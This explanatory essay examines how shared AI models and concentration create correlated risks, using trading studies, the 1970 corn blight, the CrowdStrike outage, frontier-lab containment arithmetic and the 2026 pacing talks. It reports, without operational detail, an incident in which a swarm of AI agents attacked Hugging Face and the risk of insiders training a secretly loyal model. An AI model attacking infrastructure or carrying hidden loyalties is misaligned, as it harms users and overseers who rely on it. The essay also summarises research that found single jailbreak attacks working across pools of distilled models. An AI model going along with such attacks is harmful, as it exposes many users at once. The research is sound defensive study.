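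Ross and colleagues did not test mixing directly, because each of their simulated markets used only one language model. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested it in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, using markets of 15 traders that ran small open-weight models. In the mixed markets, five traders ran a model from each of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. After a company announced that it was issuing new shares, markets with only Mistral traders produced only buy orders, and markets with only Qwen traders produced only sell orders. In mixed markets, all the orders went one way in only four of 30 runs.

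Mixing models therefore helped, but a model's share of the traders did not determine its share of the orders. When Li and Bandyopadhyay replaced a factual announcement of layoffs with one that also explained them, the share of Mistral traders that placed an order rose from 14% to 75%. Mistral's share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although it still ran a third of the traders. Total orders went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

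In a larger test with six new events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable judgement. On average, this shifted 21% of orders from some model families to others, or 14% with a second set of wordings. In half the events, which families gained depended on the wording, so a regulator could not assume that one family would always dominate. The judgements reduced net buying in all six events. A regulator who counted the models in use would have missed these changes, because the same three families were present throughout.

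These experiments measured orders rather than prices, and in the first set the researchers supplied so much background trading that prices hardly moved. The models were also small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Larger models might respond less to wording, or respond more like one another.

### Evidence from real trading

Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that by September 2026 the retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade. They add that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Direct evidence is scarce, though. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that had applied the standard market-wide measures of herding to live trading by agents.

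*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) is a small study, but it is the nearest thing to a live test of different providers' models. Zhang collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three made a buy or sell recommendation on the same stock, all three recommended buying 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Their errors correlated at 0.96, so the three were equivalent to about 1.03 independent models. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while Zhang calculated 64.9% for independent models.

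The correlation mostly reflects the models' shared tendency to recommend buying. If three advisers nearly always recommend buying, they are all wrong whenever the stock falls, and a rule of buying everything would make almost the same errors. That tendency could still affect a market, because many people following such advice would all be buying. But Zhang's figure covers only the days when all three models made a recommendation. DeepSeek advised selling in 27.5% of all its recommendations and Claude in 1.8%, so most of DeepSeek's sell recommendations must have come when at least one of the others recommended neither buying nor selling. As in the mixed simulated markets, much of the difference between models was in when they acted.

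*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares US share trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day in the preceding week of trading. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, which suggests that some of them relied on ChatGPT. Shares also moved together less, with the strongest common pattern accounting for 11% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, compared with 17% at the matching times. Market-level volatility was 27.5% lower. When ChatGPT was available, private investors' selling was followed by price falls that later reversed, which looks more like a shared overreaction than shared knowledge.

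This is the best evidence that a widely used model can synchronise real trades, but the fall in volatility is surprisingly large given how little trading fell. Investors who kept trading without ChatGPT may also have traded less alike, which would lower volatility further. But there were only 21 outages, so a few unusually calm days could account for part of the fall, even though the trading data cover 2,340 stocks. The data also don't show which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it.

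Markets do not always get worse when trading becomes more similar. A study described in the University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* followed companies across ChatGPT's release and found that private investors' trading became more alike, while trading costs fell and short-term volatility steadied. Another study, which looked at interruptions of a few hours, found higher costs and volatility when ChatGPT was available. Because the studies made different comparisons, both findings could be correct for the periods they measured.

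Research from the Federal Reserve seems at first to contradict the worry about shared models. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated an experiment that tested whether financial professionals copy each other. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value, correct 70% of the time, and could see earlier traders' decisions. In the version where copying could be profitable, four language models followed their own hints in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never copied the crowd, even when that would have earned more.

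The experiment tested whether models imitate other traders, not whether they make the same mistakes independently. Each simulated trader had its own hint, whereas real trading agents often take the same news from the same sources, so a headline can prompt them to sell together even if they ignore each other. Hansen and Lee also found that the models copied the crowd in 47% of decisions when instructions guided them towards the most profitable choice, so their independence depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the hint fell from 99% to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what both hints implied. Traders that share such a bias can make the same error even when they act independently.

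Some protections don't require traders to use different models. Wang and Saxena measured how three 2026 models reacted to market news and falling prices, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that behaved the same way. The agents caused crashes or made them deeper. The effect disappeared when the researchers added automatic halts and firm loss limits that operated outside the models. Like the limit AWS planned for its load balancers, these controls restrict damage whatever the cause, but they sometimes stop correct trades. They don't protect against slower mistakes, such as every model recommending the same few technology stocks for a year.

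## One attack that works on many models

In the simulated market, the same false comments misled three different language models. An attacker can search for inputs that many models get wrong and keep using them until someone fixes the models. A crop disease and a faulty software update show how widely damage can spread when many users share a component, although neither was a deliberate attack.

### The trait most corn had in common

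To produce hybrid corn seed, a company has to stop the seed-bearing parent from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels by hand. In the early 1960s, seed companies began to replace that labour with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, an inherited trait that prevents a plant from making fertile pollen. Bauer estimated in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85% to 90% of American corn carried the trait in 1970.

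When breeders adopted the trait, nobody knew that it made corn unusually vulnerable to southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that had done little harm in the United States. A new strain of the fungus attacked such corn in scattered fields in 1969. The next year it spread from Florida as far as Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or 15%, short of the 4.8 billion forecast, though drought caused part of the shortfall. The plant pathologist Jerald Pataky valued the lost yield at more than $1 billion. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* estimates this at about $8 billion in today's money.

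Most of the corn hybrids had the same cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, and this made them vulnerable. Yet in the spring of 1970, the researcher Art Hooker wrote that breeders were using many different inbred lines, which gave the hybrids genetic variability, according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*. Counting corn varieties would not have revealed the shared weakness, just as counting AI developers can fail to reveal training data that their models share.

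The epidemic lasted one year, and the 1971 yields were the highest on record. Farmers had planted more resistant seed than expected, but Bauer attributed the recovery mainly to cool, dry weather that held the fungus back. About 55% of the Corn Belt acreage still had slight or mild infection. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* treats the epidemic as bad luck rather than a blunder by the seed industry. That is fair to the breeders, but growing a crop in which nearly every plant shares a trait is still risky if nobody can predict which shared trait will turn out to be dangerous.

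### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells software called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of attack, and it sends out new detection rules several times a day. On 19 July 2024 it sent rules that compared 21 fields of information about an event, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests missed the mismatch because they let the 21st field match anything, so the program never needed to read it.

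CrowdStrike corrected the rules 78 minutes after releasing them, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. But the Windows machines that had already crashed could not fetch the correction, and someone had to repair each one by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

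The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Yet *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The researchers probed the hospitals' internet services from outside, so they could have counted some unrelated failures and missed some internal ones. But one of their two methods, which normally recorded about six failures a day, recorded 128 on 19 July. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as systems for viewing scans.

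Market share was a poor guide to the damage in both cases. The corn trait was in nearly 90% of the crop, but the harvest fell by about 15%. Falcon ran on a tiny fraction of the world's Windows machines, but the fault completely stopped the machines it hit, and many of the machines running Falcon belonged to organisations that other people relied on.

CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages and checks for problems before each wider release. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, the error might have crashed 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. But the last customers to get new rules wait longer for protection against a new attack.

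### The argument over software monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's reliance on Windows to a farm that grows a single crop. It cited two estimates of Windows' share of the American consumer market, 94% and more than 97%. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer had recently spread quickly because so many computers had the same flaws. Geer and colleagues argued that spare computers protect against random faults, but that protecting against an attack that can reach every computer with the same weakness requires different kinds of computers and operating systems.

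Their publisher was a trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, but the argument doesn't depend on anything Microsoft did. Geer told a reporter that if everyone used the rival system Linux, "it would be just as bad", according to *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*. In the same article, the analyst Gartenberg objected that attackers will go after any popular system, so spreading users over several systems would make each one a target. This is probably true, but each successful attack would then reach fewer people.

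In *A Rubicon*, Geer later went further, arguing that redundancy increases the risk from deliberate attacks because it copies the weakness along with the machine. Whether variety is better depends on what the attacker wants. For example, a company might run three systems, each with a 10% chance of having a flaw that an attacker can use.

| The three systems | Attacker can break at least one | Attacker can break all three |
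|---|---|---|
| Identical | 10% | 10% |
| Different, with independent flaws | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Variety makes the attacker a hundred times less likely to be able to shut down all three, but nearly three times as likely to be able to get into at least one. A hospital that wants its AI service to stay available gains from having several providers, but if it sends the same patient records to all of them, a thief has more places to steal them from.

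Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider replied to critics of monoculture in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) by dividing attacks into three kinds. Configuration attacks exploit settings that an administrator got wrong. A monoculture helps against them because staff need to learn only one system and can copy a good set-up everywhere. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself, and variety helps against them. Trust attacks exploit one machine's or person's trust in another, for example through a stolen password, and variety does little to stop them.

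Birman and Schneider recommended running one well-understood system and automatically varying its internal details from one computer to the next, so that an attack built for one copy fails on others. This gives some of the protection of variety without the need to maintain several products. It works less well against design flaws, which every copy shares. Copies of a language model usually have no such variation, because a developer serves the same parameters to millions of users.

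### Counting the attacks a pool of models can withstand

Researchers usually test AI models one at a time, or check whether an attack built for one model also works on another. Neither result tells them how many different attacks it would take to break most of the models people use. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure that does:

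systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool / number of models in the pool

An attack here is an altered version of a particular input, such as an image or a request, within a fixed limit on how much may change. A model counts as compromised if at least one of the attacks makes it give a wrong or unsafe output. The researchers calculate the score for each input and then average. For a single input and a pool of ten models, it works like this:

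| How attacks cover the ten models | Score for breaking all ten | Score for breaking half |
|---|---|---|
| One attack breaks all ten | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Three attacks break five, three and two models | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ten attacks break one model each | 1 | 0.5 |

An attacker can break every model in all three pools, so tests of individual models would show the same 100% success rate for each. Those tests wouldn't establish whether one attack works on many models. Neither would the correlation between errors that models make without an attacker, since an attacker chooses inputs that ordinary tests may never include.

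A pool of models can have a high score and still be unsafe. It scores 1 whether each model needs its own attack or no set of attacks can reach the target. The score also doesn't measure the effort each attack takes. If a program can find a new attack in minutes, needing ten instead of one barely slows an attacker down.

The score also gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one. An attack that worked on ChatGPT alone would reach more than half of the traffic to the largest chatbot sites, however different the other models were. Weighting the score by use would make it reflect concentration as well as similarity.

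Finding the true minimum for large pools would take too much computation, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. The estimate can't be too low, but it can be too high because the search may miss a better attack. Even if each search found the best next attack, their theorem guarantees only that the estimate for breaking ten models is at most 3.3 times the true minimum. A low score is therefore good evidence that the models share a weakness, but a high score may only mean that the search missed better attacks.

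### Students of the same teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested small programs that recognise handwritten digits, in three pools of 20. The programs in the first pool differed only in their random starting values. Those in the second also differed in how they were trained, and those in the third differed in design as well. The third pool needed the largest number of distinct attacks, particularly when the permitted changes to each image were small. Its programs were also slightly more accurate, at 99.2% on average compared with 98.0% in the first pool, so variety may not fully explain why it needed more attacks.

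They then trained the 20 programs in the varied pool on 240,000 more images, all labelled by a single larger model. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. As training went on, breaking 85% of the pool took markedly fewer attacks, although each program on its own stayed about as hard to break.

The language-model tests used two pools, one of six models (five Qwen and one Llama) and one of eight models from five developers. The researchers trained both pools on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, then on outputs from Claude. At each stage they tried to get the models to comply with 100 harmful requests, and another model judged the answers. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool, with the robustness score in brackets.

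| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 (0.543) | 3.07 (0.512) | 1.73 (0.288) |
| Eight models | 5.41 (0.676) | 4.07 (0.509) | 3.82 (0.478) |

By the end, breaking half of the six-model pool took an average of 1.01 attacks, close to the lowest possible figure. Neither teacher was consistently worse. DeepSeek-R1's outputs did most of the damage in the larger pool and Claude's did most in the smaller one. (The paper gives the Claude version as Opus 4.6 in its main results but as Opus 4.5 in other places.)

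A third pool contained ten very small language models, whose individual scores could be compared directly with the pool's. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the score for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The pool's score also began to fall earlier in training. A developer who tested only its own model could have concluded that little had changed.

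These results don't establish that the common teacher was the cause, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues had no comparison pool in which each student learned from a different teacher. Further training of almost any kind can weaken a language model's refusals, and models with weaker refusals will fall to more of the same attacks even if they have not become more alike. That explanation fits the digit programs less well, because they did not become much easier to break individually. But they all trained on the same extra images, which might have made them more alike even if different teachers had supplied the labels.

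All the language models were open-weight and much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the six in the first pool began without safety training. The findings therefore apply mainly to open-weight models, which dozens of developers may have trained on the outputs of a few teacher models. They are weaker evidence about how many attacks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have in common.

### One quick repair or many slow ones

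The argument for having a single supplier is that it can repair every copy at once. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard and protect all its users within hours. With an open-weight model, every organisation that downloaded a copy has to install the new version, and some never will. Developers of models distilled from the original would need to make their own repairs.

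In a hypothetical case, an attack works on a model with 10 million users and the supplier repairs the model in one day, so the total exposure is 10 million user-days. If the same users were divided equally among ten models, and the attack worked on only three of them but repairs took ten days on average, the total would be 30 million user-days. The single model would leave more than three times as many people exposed at the peak, but with a third of the total exposure.

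A single supplier is therefore the better choice against harm that builds up slowly, such as a fraud that finds new victims every day. Against a worm that reaches every vulnerable machine within the hour, the repair comes too late, and the number of machines vulnerable at the start matters more. CrowdStrike's correction took only 78 minutes, but it didn't help the computers that had already crashed.

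### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

When the shared component is a mathematical method, buying from different suppliers doesn't protect users. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure, during tests of models it had not yet released. The flaws are mathematical, so every correct implementation of an affected method has them. The companies did not name the methods and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

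It is hard for users to adopt different methods, because two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same one. If half the world's websites moved to one method and half to another, every browser would still need both, and an attacker who broke either could read half the traffic. It makes more sense for everyone to leave the weak method quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to move critical systems sooner.

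Large suppliers can speed this up for everyone else. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two labs in backing the US government's call for a faster move, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Together they make the most widely used browsers and phone software and run the largest clouds, so their updates can reach billions of devices. Equipment whose makers no longer issue updates will take longer to switch. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and may be able to decrypt later.

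A fast replacement is possible only because a different method was ready. The US standards body NIST had already published standards designed to resist quantum computers, and these use different mathematics without the newly found weaknesses. Variety still helped, even though most users had not yet adopted the tested alternative.

The alternatives can also have flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that researchers using Claude found in July 2026. It significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, so the discovery came early enough to be useful. Engineers can also guard against an undiscovered flaw in a new method by combining it with an older one, so that an attacker has to break both to read a message. The combination is somewhat slower, and it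 adds little protection if the older method is one the two labs have found to be weak.

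## One frontier AI project or several

More providers make an AI service more reliable, but they can also make a dangerous leak more likely. Continuity, which means keeping a service running, requires only one working provider, but containment requires every developer to keep control of its dangerous models. If thieves copy a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, from one laboratory, good security at the others doesn't help. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, discusses an incident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026). Rival labs' precautions did not protect Hugging Face from that attack.

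### At least one failure, or all of them

Suppose each frontier project (one that builds the most capable models) independently has a 1% chance each year of a disastrous release or theft. With *n* projects, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that all fail is 0.01ⁿ.

| Projects | At least one fails in a year | All fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
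| 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 20 | 18.2% | Practically zero |

The chance of at least one failure increases with the number of years in the same way as with the number of projects. Over ten years, it is 9.6% for one project and 39.5% for five. Five projects that run for two years each carry the same risk as one that runs for ten.

As in the example of an attacker facing three systems, shared weaknesses make it more likely that all the projects fail but less likely that at least one does. The next table keeps each project's risk at 1% but varies how much of that risk comes from a cause that hits all the projects at once, such as a flaw in security software they all use.

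| Part of each project's risk with a shared cause | At least one of five fails | All five fail | At least one of twenty fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 18.2% |
| Half | 3.0% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of failures among five projects is the same in every row, one every 20 years. Shared causes bunch the failures, so more years pass without any. That helps containment only if the first failure does most of the harm. Bunching reduces the expected damage if a thief with one stolen model gains little from four similar ones, but leaves it unchanged if each stolen model does separate damage.

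### Proposals for a single project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all kinds of intellectual work. The commission wanted the US to develop AGI before China, not to prevent leaks. It also recommended long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so its programme might have left several developers in place.

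Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly. A CERN for AI that worked alongside private labs would add a project without replacing any. By the arithmetic above, a sixth project with the same 1% risk raises the yearly chance of a failure from 4.9% to 5.9%. By contrast, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This would reduce the number of projects to one, but only if its members could enforce the ban on everyone else.

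Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, has published *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty. Forethought has also discussed an "Intelsat model", named after the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project.

Supporters of a single project expect it to end racing between labs, pool their computing power and leave fewer sites to guard. It might also be easier to audit and quicker to repair. Some supporters compare building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls represent disasters. Several independent projects make more draws, and none can order the others to stop.

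### How racing raises the risk

The urn comparison treats the proportion of bad balls as fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that competition can raise it. In their model, each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI is safe is the winning team's *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

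Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the most skilled leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own to just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will stay behind only if that is at least as good, so the leader can take precautions of at most

*s* = Δ / *e*

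or full precautions if Δ exceeds *e*. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in skill, so Δ shrinks and the leader takes more risk. The table applies this to teams whose skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4.

| Teams | Chance of disaster when *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster when *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 5 | 45% | 27% |
| 20 | 81% | 64% |

When the enmity between teams, *e*, is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Five teams at *e* = 0.5 run only slightly more risk than two teams at *e* = 1, so better relations among five hostile labs could reduce risk nearly as much as removing three of them.

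Even in this model, adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners, a larger field is more likely to include a team skilled enough to take precautions and still win. If skill runs from 0 to 10 and *e* is 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with four, then rises to 9% with ten.

The model is a weak argument for reducing the number of teams to one. It assumes that full precautions make AI perfectly safe, so a lone team, which takes full precautions, never causes a disaster. Nobody knows how to make AI perfectly safe yet, and a project without rivals could still fail through ignorance or carelessness. The model also leaves out regulators and anything that labs learn by checking each other's work.

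### The case against one Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote that centralising Western AGI development in one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They were very unsure of this, but they also thought nobody should be very confident that centralisation would be good.

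Competition pushes companies to sell their best systems widely and cheaply. A single project would have much less reason to, so everyone else could be left with far weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. A small group that controlled both the project and the government might be able to seize power permanently. The project could be given market rules and legal limits, such as a ban on political lobbying. But Forethought points out that such limits would be easier to abandon because they would be a matter of policy, not of commercial survival. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also suggests that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government.

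A single project would also lose the scrutiny of rivals. Insiders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few people outside the leading labs have the skill to detect this. If four outside labs each had an independent 30% chance of spotting it, all four would miss it 24% of the time. As with continuity, one competent and honest lab can be enough to expose wrongdoing.

A single project would also expose everyone to the same mistakes. If it misjudged its safety training, there would be no independently built model to compare with its own or to use instead. Models from rival companies already share many errors, so this loss would be smaller than it sounds.

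The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling America's computing power could lengthen America's lead and leave it more time for safety work later. But China might respond by centralising too, by trying harder to steal the model weights, or even by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified its project as a race against China might also find it politically difficult to slow down.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the economic argument that a single project is coming anyway because the cost of training will drive out all but one developer. Forethought adds that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

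Davidson and Hadshar give power so much weight partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. They note that many people's estimates are higher. Someone who thinks the danger is much greater could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it would be more careful.

### Whether each project's risk stays the same

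The containment arithmetic assumes that a merged project would have the same 1% yearly risk as each of the five it replaced. Merging would still improve containment as long as the merged project's yearly risk was below 4.9%. The five projects could together match a single project at 1% if each cut its own risk to 0.2%.

Merging could raise or lower the risk. A single project could spend more on security and use the government's own experts. But it would be a more valuable target, and Forethought expects that it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. Some of the risk grows with the number of projects, because each has its own security system, and some grows with the total number of staff and buildings. Suppose half of each lab's 1% risk comes from its staff and buildings. A project as large as all five labs together would then have a yearly risk of about 3%, so merging would remove only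 about two-fifths of the original 4.9%. If stronger attackers then raised the risk by two-thirds, that reduction would be lost.

The risk at each separate project isn't fixed either. If racing doubled it to 2%, the chance that at least one of five fails would be 9.6%. If governments required and helped pay for much better security, and this cut each project's risk to 0.2%, that chance would be 1%. Reducing every lab's risk by four-fifths therefore lowers the chance of a containment failure as much as closing four of the five labs, and rivals can still scrutinize each other.

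Labs also differ in how much risk they pose. If four careful labs have a risk of 0.2% each and a careless one has 4%, the total is 4.8%. Closing a careful lab would cut the total to 4.6%, while raising the careless one to the others' standard would cut it to 1%. A government that can identify the riskiest lab can therefore reduce risk more by targeting that lab than by closing one at random.

Forethought acknowledges that it is uncertain whether governments can regulate several labs this well. Some readers of its analysis replied that rules strong enough to restrain every lab would in effect be centralisation. One useful difference is that labs under common rules can still examine each other's models and publish what they find, which the departments of a single secret project could not easily do.

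### Pacing with a handful of developers

An agreement to slow down is a containment problem, because one developer that breaks it can restart the race. If each signatory has an independent 95% chance of keeping to the agreement for a year, the chance that all of them do is 77% with five signatories and 36% with twenty, so the small number of leading labs should make agreement easier. Several of these labs tried to reach such an agreement between September and December 2026.

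In September, Amodei proposed three steps: labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

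In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add required risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. One suggestion was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, and a lower score is better. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits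 to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures.

Labs rarely share such data, as Kaplan notes, and an exchange this quick would have been harder to arrange among twenty companies. But the labs had exchanged only information, and the harder parts of an agreement were still missing in early December. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for breaking the rules. The accord was voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its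 terms as "police yourselves".

The labs also disagreed about the measure. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not cover. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) found that the capabilities of open-weight models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading labs' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

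Labs still have an incentive to cheat when there are only a few of them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, which needs only two players. Each does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would gain if both held back. Constantin reported OpenAI's statement that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Having few players helps mainly if each can see what the others are doing and respond, so the outside evaluators may matter more than the number of signatures.

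Concentration makes labs easier to bring together, but it also gives competition authorities more reason to object, because a few companies that hold most of a market look like a cartel when they agree to hold back their products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei likewise expects some kinds of coordination to need government support.

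The interests of those labs are a further difficulty. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A limit that only the current leaders can afford to meet would keep out new competitors, even if the people who proposed it were sincere. However, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the proposal by Altman and Brockman, states that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

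These months are therefore modest evidence that a few developers can start talking quickly, but not yet that they can make binding commitments. They also don't show how much the small number of developers mattered, because the Hugging Face attack and the speed of AI progress had alarmed many people at the same time and might have brought a larger group together too.

### Training in one place, service in several

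Containment depends on how many organisations hold the most dangerous models, while continuity depends on how many can serve customers, which can be a different number. Forethought suggests a central project limited to pretraining (the first and most expensive stage of training) and safety tests. The project would be required to share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access.

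If a central project shared its model weights with several companies, customers would still have a choice of suppliers, and the project could not charge them monopoly prices. But the weights could be stolen from any company that received them, so containment would improve only for the newest models, which the project had not yet shared. The companies' products would also all inherit the shared model's flaws. If the project instead kept the weights and let companies use the models only through its own servers, thieves would have one target instead of many, but a failure of those servers would interrupt every company's service.

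## How power grids and reactors decide how much redundancy is enough

However many projects train the most capable models, someone has to decide how much spare capacity to keep for the services that run them. AI companies have no common standard for this. Grid operators follow a fixed rule, and nuclear engineers estimate how often duplicate machines fail together.

### The N−1 rule in electricity grids

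A grid meets the N−1 rule if it can lose any one line, generator or transformer without overloading the rest or cutting off customers elsewhere. Planners check this in a computer model by removing each component in turn, recalculating the power flows, and looking for overloaded lines and unstable voltages. Under NERC's *TPL-001-5.1*, the planning standard for North America, they must draw up a plan to correct any failure they find. Control room operators repeat the check at least every half hour, using the grid's actual condition.

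Some double losses also count. The table simplifies the categories in NERC's *Standard TPL-001-4* (2017), which the current version largely keeps.

| What fails | What planners must ensure |
|---|---|
| One component | Supply continues, except to customers connected directly to the lost part |
| One line, then another after operators have adjusted the grid | The grid stays stable, but operators may cut off some customers |
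| Two circuits on the same towers | The same |
| Two components before operators can adjust the grid | Nothing specific, though planners must study the worst cases |

The middle rows differ from the last because their losses are separated in time or share a cause. After a first loss, operators change which power stations run so that the grid can survive another. In Italy in 2003, the second line failed 24 minutes after the first, before operators had made a large enough change. Two circuits on the same towers have their own category because one storm can bring down both.

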